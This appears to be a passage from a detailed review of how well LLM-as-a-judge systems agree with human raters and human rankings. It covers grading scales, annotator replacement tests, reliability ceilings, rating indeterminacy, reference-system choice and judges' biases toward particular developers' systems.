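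The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The students gave almost every step a 4 or a 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but with so little variation, chance would produce most of that agreement. Averaging three raters with an alpha of 0.09 gives a score with a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students had in common could reach a correlation of only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23) with that score. Compared with that limit, 0.33 is respectable and 0.16 is still poor. The judges' own consistency also fell to an alpha of 0.08 on another question, whether the analysis was concise.

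### The effect of the grading scale

Developers who use absolute scores also have to choose a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges and twelve graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could use fractions, so only the range of the numbers changed. Agreement between the judges' average and the students' average, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure also falls when one side is consistently harsher.

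With 150 items, the advantage of the 0–5 scale over 0–100 is too small to matter much, and 0–10 was the best scale for the MT-Bench items. The choice of judge affected agreement far more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B.

Despite the high overall figures, agreement varied widely between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same and 0.862 for toxicity, but 0.582 for SummEval summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench. Yet the judges' scores differed from the students' by an average of 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench, less than the 10.2% on sentence similarity. Sentence pairs range from identical to unrelated, so an error of half a point rarely changes which pair scores higher. The same error often changes the order when most answers deserve similar marks, as is usually the case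 when comparing evenly matched systems.

Changing the scale could also change how a judge ranked the answers. The three sets of scores from the same judge agreed at about 0.95 on toxicity but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. Scores from studies that used different scales are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies used the same judge.

### When judges match people as well as people match each other

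Defenders of judges argue that agreement between two people is a fair standard, since judges replace people. Several benchmarks from 2026 include this comparison. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge decides whether a model's reply violates a given rule. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, it grades proposed scientific laws on criteria such as validity. The judge in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* classifies what a model does with its claim after a user disagrees. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge checks answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a list of criteria.

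| | Kappa, judge with individual people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws?* | 0.66–0.88 | 0.62–0.91 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.64–0.69 | 0.82 |
| *NormasTCU* | 0.32–0.53 | 0.55–0.73 |

The defenders are right about the first two benchmarks, where the judge and the people followed the same detailed definitions. But the exam judge also had detailed criteria and still did clearly worse than people, mostly because it accepted answers that both reviewers would have failed. Such leniency can distort a ranking because it favors systems that often come close to a correct answer without reaching it.

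Equal kappas can also hide different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge sorted claims into four categories, and it agreed with the two human raters on only 45% of the items where both had chosen the same category. It therefore made many errors on cases that people found clear, although the kappas suggest that the judge and the people were equally unsure. With only two categories, whether the model kept or dropped its claim, agreement on such items rose to 85%. *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns about this problem and proposes analysing items separately by how much the human raters agreed on them.

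Some comparisons favour the judge by measuring its agreement with the majority vote of a group. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a judge of how AI agents work together agreed with the majority vote of four experts on one question with a kappa of 0.71, while the experts agreed with one another with a kappa of only 0.40. The majority vote is less noisy than any single expert, so a fifth expert would probably also have agreed with it more than with the individual experts.

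*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that the average of three judges correlated with the average of three people at 0.78. That is well below the correlation of about 0.88 that two separate groups of three people should reach, given the paper's figure of 0.71 between individual people. The paper describes the judges' 0.78 as "at least as high as" that 0.71, but averages should correlate more strongly than individual ratings.

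*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned the defenders' argument into a statistical test and found that judges can sometimes replace people. The test required the same people to label every item, which is not the case in many datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It draws a random sample of items with three human labels each and measures how well the labels agree. It then replaces one label per item with the judge's and measures agreement again. This is repeated many times, and the judge passes if the loss of agreement stays within a set margin in at least 95% of the samples. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha has to stay above 0.56 when the judge's labels are included.

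Omar and colleagues applied this test to 18 judges and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of five prompts for each judge. The 47% may be somewhat too high, because trying five prompts gives a judge five chances to pass by luck. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task.

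A developer can run the same test on about 100 items from their task, each labelled by at least three people. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if the raters' agreement with each other is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgment for the model to match. A judge that passes can replace a typical member of the group that supplied the labels, but it may still disagree with a minority of that group or with other raters.

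## Which people the judge is compared with

A judge can agree well with one group of people and hardly at all with another, even when both groups rated the same texts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports this result for SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Most datasets merge all their raters' scores into one, but SummEval keeps the experts' scores separate from the crowdworkers'.

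### One judge and two panels

Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B score the summaries and correlated its scores with the average of each panel:

| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

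Each crowdworker agreed fairly well with the other four, so they were not scoring at random. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did, so the judge was not too weak to predict them. Length does not explain the crowd's scores, which correlated with it at 0.09 or less. Crowdworkers might have been rating each summary's overall quality, since they tended to give it similar scores on all four criteria, but their overall scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.07.

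Larger judges came closer to the experts but not to the crowd. These are the average correlations for six sizes of Qwen2.5, in billions of parameters:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the experts | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| With the crowd | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A developer who had only the crowd's scores would conclude that the judge's capability makes no difference.

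The crowd's scores are also useless for ranking these systems. Differences between the systems explain 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance alone would produce. A ranking based on the crowd's averages would mostly reflect chance, so a judge that disagreed with it would not necessarily be wrong.

It is unclear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Differences between articles explain 11% to 16% of the variation in their scores, compared with about 6% by chance. Most of what they agreed on therefore concerned individual summaries, yet it was almost unrelated to the experts' scores, the summaries' length or the systems that wrote them. A data error that attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same article could produce this pattern, because the workers would still agree with one another and their scores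 would still vary by article. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but Narayanan's checks of rater agreement could not detect one.

Even if the data are sound, expertise may not have caused the gap. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowd rated only once. Narayanan also tested just one model family with one prompt. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual items. Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked machine translation systems quite differently. Some automatic metrics were closer to the professionals than the crowd was.

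### The ceiling on a correlation

Even well-chosen raters disagree, which limits how well any judge can correlate with them. A panel's average score consists of the view its members share plus some leftover noise. Its reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the shared view. A judge that reproduced this view perfectly would still miss the noise, so its correlation with the panel's average would be

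highest possible correlation = √reliability

If the shared view has variance V, the covariance between the judge's scores and the panel's average is also V, because the noise is unrelated to the judge's scores. The standard deviation is √V for the judge's scores and √(V / reliability) for the panel's average. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which equals √reliability.

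More raters mean less noise. If two single raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On relevance, r was 0.453 for the experts, so three experts have a reliability of 0.713 and the ceiling is 0.84. The judge's correlation of 0.59 is about 70% of that ceiling. With only one expert, the ceiling would be 0.67 and the same judge's correlation would be only about 0.47. Correlations from panels of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

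Dividing a correlation by its ceiling corrects for the noise, but it barely changes the gap between the two panels. The crowd's reliability on relevance was 0.82, so its ceiling was 0.91. The correction therefore raises the judge's correlation with the crowd only from 0.073 to 0.080.

A panel can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose five people who are supposed to rate accuracy all rate how interesting the topic is. If they agree closely, their reliability and the ceiling will be high, because the formula counts a shared misunderstanding as part of the shared view. But a judge that rates accuracy will have a correlation near zero with their ratings.

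Reliability also rises when raters influence one another. In SummEval, the experts' agreement rose from an alpha of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. They may have corrected real mistakes or given in to their colleagues, and alpha would rise in either case. Developers who want to rank systems should also check whether the panel's scores differ between systems by more than chance would explain. The panel can't validate a ranking without such differences, but finding them doesn't show that the panel values the right qualities.

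### Comparing the judge with each rater

Calderon and colleagues check whether a judge represents a panel as well as the panel's own members do, instead of setting a minimum correlation. Their alternative annotator test leaves out one rater at a time and compares that rater and the judge with the rest of the panel. Suppose three experts give an answer 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, and the judge gives it 7. When the test leaves out the expert who gave a 9, the judge's score is closer than that expert's to the remaining scores of 6 and 7.

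Repeating this for every item gives the rate at which the judge does at least as well as the expert, and vice versa. The judge beats the expert if its rate is significantly higher than the expert's rate minus ε, an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

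They tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench and SummEval. Adding four human-scored examples to the prompt allowed two models to pass on SummEval, partly because the examples showed how generous the experts were. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, while most models gave a 5 to only about 30%.

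Mistral 7B passed on consistency even without examples because it also gave mostly 5s, but its overall correlation with the experts was only 0.12. A judge that gives almost every answer the same score can therefore pass as a typical rater but be useless for ranking systems.

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a benchmark of law exam questions from the University of Zurich, with ε set to 0. Their judge takes the lowest of the scores given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Three legal experts marked 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by an average of 1.95 points. When each expert was left out in turn, the judge was closer than that expert to the other two on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, so it beat all three.

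This is good evidence that the judge gives typical marks, but weaker evidence that it grades better than a lawyer. The lawyers' marks correlated well despite large differences, which suggests that some lawyers were stricter than others. A judge of average strictness would give marks closer to the rest of the panel's than a very strict or lenient lawyer would, even if it were no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Fan and colleagues also appear to have compared several judges on the same 50 answers, so the one they chose may have done well partly by luck.

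The result also depends on who is on the panel. Calderon and colleagues warn that developers could help a judge pass by recruiting weak raters, and they ask researchers to report how well the raters agree. If only one trusted expert is available, they suggest checking whether the judge or a group of non-experts matches that expert better.

Omar and colleagues checked their later version of the test on images with known correct labels. Individual people had labelled these images with 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but the test cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters. If most raters make the same mistake, a judge that repeats it will look better than one that gets the answer right.

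A judge can also pass when compared with the whole panel of raters but fail when compared with some groups within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four of the judges Omar and colleagues tested passed overall. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters. A judge is more likely to fail by chance when it takes 13 tests, but a developer whose users belong mainly to one group should still test the judge against raters from that group.

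### Items on which people are unsure

An average can also hide a judge's errors on easy items. *Beyond correlation* reports an analysis of MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet then did the same task. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was:

| Items | People with one another | Judge with the majority of people |
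|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge appears as good as people overall only because of the items on which people disagreed. When all five people agreed, the judge gave a different answer 11% of the time. On SNLI, a similar dataset, it did so 20% of the time.

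The table exaggerates the contrast. People agree perfectly in the second row because the researchers selected those items for unanimity, and a sixth person might have disagreed on some of them. In the last two rows, the judge has the usual advantage of being compared with the majority. Even a coin flip can look good on disputed items, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, it always matches one of them. The judge's error rate on clear items is therefore more informative, ideally compared with that of a new human rater.

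Mistral Large 2 had a similar problem when scoring the coherence of SummEval summaries. Its alpha with the experts was 0.49 overall but only 0.35 on summaries that all three experts had scored the same. The experts agreed most often on very good and very bad summaries, but Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5. A judge like this will understate the gap between the best and worst systems.

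### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Sometimes a judge and a person disagree because two answers are reasonable. A comment such as "Nice work, genius" may be toxic or friendly, depending on whether it is sarcastic. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when raters must choose only one answer. People who see both readings may mostly choose "not toxic", while a judge that also accepts both may mostly choose "toxic". Measured agreement will then be low, even though the people and the judge interpret the comment the same way.

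Collecting more single-choice labels does not solve this. If 65 of 100 people call a comment toxic, all 100 may be certain of their answers. Or 50 may be certain that it is toxic, 20 may be certain that it is not, and 30 may accept both answers and split evenly. "Toxic" is a defensible answer to 65 people in the first case and to 80 in the second. A moderator who removes comments when at least 70% of people find "toxic" defensible would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues proved that the labels can distinguish such cases only if the options cover every possibility, for example by including "could be either".

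*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* gives a toxicity example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first among judges when raters had to choose one answer. Mistral Small ranked second to last, but was the best judge when raters could accept both answers. With both answers allowed, Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. The paper's final version covers eleven tasks and nine commercial models, and finds that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one the proposed method selects.

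These figures show how badly the usual method can fail, not how often it does. The datasets do not record which people would have accepted both answers, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions based on how the judges behaved. In their simulations, collecting both kinds of label for just 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. For pairwise comparisons, a simpler solution is to tell people and the judge to call a tie whenever either answer could reasonably win.

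### Popular preference, expert judgment and correctness

A developer who wants a judge to "agree with people" may have one of three targets in mind. Popular preference is what a product's users would choose, which the votes on Chatbot Arena are meant to measure. Expert judgment is what qualified people think of an answer after examining it. Correctness is whether the answer is right, regardless of people's opinions.

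Two systems can rank differently depending on whether they are compared by users' preferences, experts' preferences or an answer key. Suppose chatbots X and Y answer 100 medical questions. Users prefer X's friendlier answers on 60 of them. Doctors prefer Y on 55 because X often leaves out important warnings. According to the answer key, X names the right condition 88 times and Y 85 times. A judge that ranks X first agrees with the users and the answer key but not with the doctors.

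The target also determines how to interpret disagreement among raters. If the target is user preference and 60% of users prefer X's answer to a question, a judge that has to pick a winner can agree with at most 60% of them. More careful rating would not remove that split, because the users want different things. The panel therefore has to resemble the product's users. When the target is expert judgment, some of the disagreement is noise, and averaging scores from a larger number of qualified raters reduces it.

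When the goal is to measure correctness, a judge that disagrees with people may be right. On the images that people labelled with 94% accuracy, a perfect judge would match a typical person only 94% of the time. A judge that notices factual errors will disagree with voters who miss them, which may help explain why some cheaper judges agree with Arena's voters more often than more expensive ones do.

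## Whether rankings made by judges match human rankings

A judge can disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank systems as people do, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites research by Mehri and Eskenazi on conversational systems in which the automatic and human rankings matched perfectly, although agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

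Errors that favour some systems do not cancel out, but whether they change the ranking depends on the gaps between the systems. Suppose a judge scores ten systems alternately 2.5 points too low and 2.5 points too high, starting with the best. If the true scores of neighbouring systems are 6 points apart, the judge ranks them all correctly. If they are 2 points apart, the judge swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. That reverses 5 of the 45 pairs and lowers tau from 1 to 0.78. The judge is equally biased in both cases, so a developer learns little from tau without knowing how far apart the systems were.

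### Forty-eight judges and 63 systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges on 63 systems' answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena-Hard. Ten language models, each scoring the answers in four formats, made up 40 of the judges. The other eight were reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give each answer a single quality score. The researchers compared the judges' rankings with a human ranking of 59 of the systems, based on about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts.

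The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a tau of 0.83, which means that it put about 150 of the 1,711 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Its score depended partly on the format. Judges gave an answer a score from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", compared it with an answer from an early version of GPT-4, or said whether it was good. In the last format, the score was the probability that the judge assigned to "yes" rather than "no". These are the taus for six of the ten models:

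| Judge | 0 to 100 | Five labels | Comparison with GPT-4 | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Gera and colleagues conclude that the format matters nearly as much as the model. In their statistical analysis, the model had the larger effect overall, but the best format depended heavily on the model. Changing the format moved Mistral Large's tau by 0.44, while the six models' taus differed by only 0.15 when they all scored from 0 to 100. How scores were turned into a ranking made no significant difference.

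The two formats in which judges give an absolute score did best on average, although many researchers recommend comparisons. GPT-4o was the main exception. Comparisons might have done better if the judges had compared all the systems with each other, rather than comparing each one only with an early version of GPT-4.

URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached a tau of 0.82, level with GPT-4o. Small reward models can therefore rank systems as well as much larger general models, though some do worse, such as Eurus-RM-7b at 0.64. All of these judges date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's models would rank today's systems.

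The choice of prompts also affects how closely a judge's ranking matches the human one. Gao and colleagues ranked 18 systems with 12 judges, using prompts from either AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. In pairwise comparison, all 12 judges came closer to the human ranking with Arena-Hard's prompts. Among the stronger judges, Qwen2.5-72B improved most, from a Spearman correlation of 0.49 to 0.84. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena users, so they probably resemble the questions that people voted on.

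### Decisive judges and biased judges

Gera and colleagues also looked for traits that distinguish judges that rank systems well from those that rank them badly. They compared the judges' win rates with people's for 968 pairs of systems and found that many judges exaggerated how often the stronger system wins. When people preferred the stronger system 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time.

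They measured this decisiveness by fitting an S-shaped curve, the cumulative beta distribution, to each judge's win rates. The curve's single parameter, α, is 1 if the judge's win rates match people's. At an α of 2, a human win rate of 60% becomes 65% and one of 80% becomes 90%. At an α of 5, they become 73% and 98%. GPT-4o had an α of 5.5 when choosing among five labels, while Llama 3.1 8B had an α of 0.6 in the yes-or-no format, so it shrank the gaps between win rates instead of widening them.

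A judge that exaggerates the gaps between systems is not necessarily wrong. If each of nine people independently had a 60% chance of preferring system X, a majority would prefer it 73% of the time, which is exactly what an α of 5 gives. A judge that follows the majority view will therefore look more decisive than individual voters. Gera and colleagues offer differences between voters as one possible explanation for the exaggeration. The other is that judges rely on superficial signs of a strong system, and the large differences in α between judges suggest that this plays a part. In either case, exaggeration keeps the systems in the same order and makes the gaps between them easier to detect with few questions.

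A judge's bias towards a system is more harmful. Gera and colleagues define it as the judge's win rate for that system minus the human win rate, averaged over all opponents and corrected for decisiveness. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Humans ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Bias towards a judge's own model was less consistent and was statistically significant in only 4 of 20 cases, all with Llama models.

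The standard deviation of these biases across systems measures how unevenly a judge treats them. It ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points of win rate. Judges with more uneven biases ranked systems less accurately (a correlation of −0.56 with tau), and more decisive judges ranked them more accurately (0.55). Unevenness and decisiveness were almost unrelated. Llama 3.1 8B in the yes-or-no format had the smallest spread of biases but a tau of only 0.74, probably because it also shrank the gaps between systems, so even small biases could reverse them.

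Benchmarks that test judges on single pairs of answers do not measure these traits. Gera and colleagues found that judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems, although the study used somewhat different prompts and some reward models may be overfitted to that benchmark. Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using one set of human-labelled answers to order the judges twice, once by accuracy on single pairs and once by how well each judge ranked the systems. The two orders differed substantially.

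### Systems of similar quality

A benchmark can also correlate highly with human rankings while separating few pairs of models. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, warned that Spearman's correlation does not account for the uncertainty in each model's score. MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 91.3% with Chatbot Arena, but its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of model pairs. When LMSYS took the intervals into account, MT-Bench's agreement with Chatbot Arena was only 26.1%. Arena-Hard, the benchmark LMSYS was introducing, uses many more prompts and had 89.1% agreement on the same measure.

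Gao and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs of systems with similar human scores. They kept only pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap, so that people's preference was clear. Nearly every judge's tau fell sharply as the human scores got closer. With GPT-4o as judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 25 points for systems about 40 Chatbot Arena points apart. On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated system about 56% of the time.

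Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, instead selected pairs of systems with similar scores on the automatic benchmark. This is closer to the developer's question of whether a small gain on the benchmark means that people would prefer the new model. They limited the difference in scores to 2 points on most benchmarks and 0.5 on MT-Bench, to match the gains that recent papers typically report.

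| Benchmark | Tau with the human ranking, all pairs | Tau, pairs within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 |

A tau of 0.87 means about 93% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.20 means only 60% are. By Xu and colleagues' count, more than 90% of recent papers on training models with human preferences report results only from AlpacaEval. A typical gain in such a paper is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

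Some of the drop may come from noise in the human ranking. Xu and colleagues did not exclude pairs whose order is uncertain in the votes, and even a perfect judge could disagree with an order decided by chance. Gao and colleagues did exclude such pairs and still found a sharp fall, so noise cannot fully explain it. Larger gains are more trustworthy. For all pairs less than 10 points apart on the length-corrected AlpacaEval, tau was 0.73, which means the judge put about 87% of the pairs in the same order as people did.

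### The choice of the reference system

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every system with one fixed reference system, or anchor. The choice of anchor can change the ranking even with human votes. Xu and colleagues ranked systems from 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes, using only comparisons with one anchor at a time. The tau between these rankings and the official human ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the anchor.

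These rankings use far fewer votes than the official one, so chance must account for part of the mismatch. It cannot account for all of it, because GPT-4-1106-preview, which AlpacaEval also uses as its reference system, had the most votes of the ten models tested and produced the worst ranking. When a reference system beats nearly every opponent, opponents of different quality get similar scores.

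Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied the effect with language-model judges in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Five open models judged every pair among 22 systems on 750 prompts, making about 866,000 comparisons in total. The researchers then re-ranked the systems using only the comparisons with one reference system, and did this with each of the 22 as the reference.

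Systems from the middle of the ranking worked best as references. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the reference gave a tau of 0.96 with the ranking from all pairs. The strongest system, OpenAI's o3, gave the lowest tau, 0.82. It also gave the lowest tau with the human ranking, 0.32, compared with an average of 0.48 for all reference systems.

The judge preferred o3 to every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts show that o3 is strong, but they do not help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two systems if they get different results against the reference system. On average, 45% of the prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any reference.

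This also determines how many prompts a benchmark needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it takes 617 informative prompts to reliably detect that one system does better than another on 55% of them. That would require about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the reference, and about 1,010 even with o3 Mini. The current version of Arena-Hard, which they used, has only 750.

They conclude that the choice of reference system matters about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst reference system to the best raised tau with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18 when the judges compared all pairs. Comparing these ranges somewhat overstates the effect of the reference system, because there were 22 reference systems and only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger group are usually further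 apart. The standard deviations are a fairer comparison, and they are similar, at 0.06 across reference systems for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.07 across judges.

Even when all pairs of systems were compared, the five judges' taus with the human ranking were only 0.33 to 0.51, far below the best results in *JuStRank*. The 22 systems were probably closer in quality than those in *JuStRank*. Also, the human scores came from Chatbot Arena's general leaderboard, while the prompts were mostly difficult technical questions. A better reference system cannot correct for either difference.

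Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are at most three systems, since this requires no more judgments than comparing each with an outside reference. A developer testing whether a new method beats an existing one should compare the two directly. For a longer ranking, a mid-ranking reference system is best, and a small trial can identify one. In their tests, judging ten prompts for a few systems predicted well how informative each possible reference would be.

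Using several reference systems can help too. WildBench, another benchmark, compares each system with three models of different strength. For systems less than 2 points apart, Xu and colleagues found a tau of 0.46 with the combined score and 0 or lower with any single reference. But using three references takes three times as many judge calls as using one. When Xu and colleagues spread a fixed number of calls over several reference systems on AlpacaEval, the ranking did not consistently improve.

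### Five recent judges and 4,000 human votes

The judges in these studies mostly saw different questions than the voters did, which makes any mismatch harder to interpret. Han and Kim avoided this problem by giving judges comparisons that people had already voted on. Their 4,000 comparisons come from Chatbot Arena votes cast between April and July 2025 and cover 33 pairs among nine systems. Slightly more than half are in English. They excluded comparisons that the voter had called a tie or in which the voter had rated both answers bad.

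They preregistered the prompt, the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the verdicts. They expected low agreement on single verdicts (a median kappa below 0.6) but similar rankings (a median tau above 0.8). The median kappa was low, as expected, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order (of 36) | Same result in both answer orders |
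|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 79% |

The low kappas partly reflect the study's design. The sample contained no comparisons that voters had called ties, but judges could still declare a tie, so each tie they declared counted as a disagreement. These ties made up 12% to 22% of the results. Each comparison also had only one vote, and another person might have voted differently.

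The two low-cost judges at the top of the table matched Chatbot Arena's voters better than the larger Claude models did. Han and Kim caution that this does not make the two judges more correct. The study did not test whether the larger models give more weight to accuracy.

The sample is also small for comparing rankings. A tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 differ by only four pairs of systems. Han and Kim simulated judges that made the same number of errors at random, and all five observed taus fell within the simulated range. The differences in kappa are more reliable because each judge decided about 4,000 comparisons.

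The errors followed a pattern by developer. The figures below show how many percentage points, on average, a judge scored each company's systems above or below the voters' score. The columns follow the voters' ranking from left to right, with Google and OpenAI sharing the first four places and Anthropic's three systems in the last three.

| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
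|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku overrate the systems that voters liked most and underrate those that voters liked least. A decisive judge would do the same, and this does not change the ranking. It could also explain why Flash-Lite seems to favour Google's systems and Haiku seems to disfavour Anthropic's. Han and Kim did not correct for decisiveness, so these two results are weak evidence that either judge favours or disfavours its own developer's systems.

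The other three judges favour Anthropic's systems, which the voters ranked last, and decisiveness cannot explain this. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh. Luna favours Anthropic's systems even more strongly, although Luna comes from another company. Moving the three Claude systems from the bottom to the top would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs, so this preference could account for most of Luna's 15 errors. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little, so Luna's poor result may not apply to normal use.

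### Repeating the comparison with another provider's judge

A developer without human labels may check a result by running a second judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite on the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a statistically significant preference. They counted a result as replicated when two judges significantly preferred the same system.

| Judges | Pairs with a significant result | Results that matched the voters |
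|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 90% of replicated results matched the voters, compared with 80% of single-judge results. The whole improvement came from removing Luna's mistakes, which left the developer without an answer for 15 of the 23 pairs. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other didn't help because both made the same single mistake.

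Comparing two judges can therefore expose a bad one, but their agreement does not show that either is right. The same is true of individual verdicts. In Arena's study of self-preference, which Han and Kim cite, voters agreed with only 60.6% of the twelve judges' unanimous verdicts.

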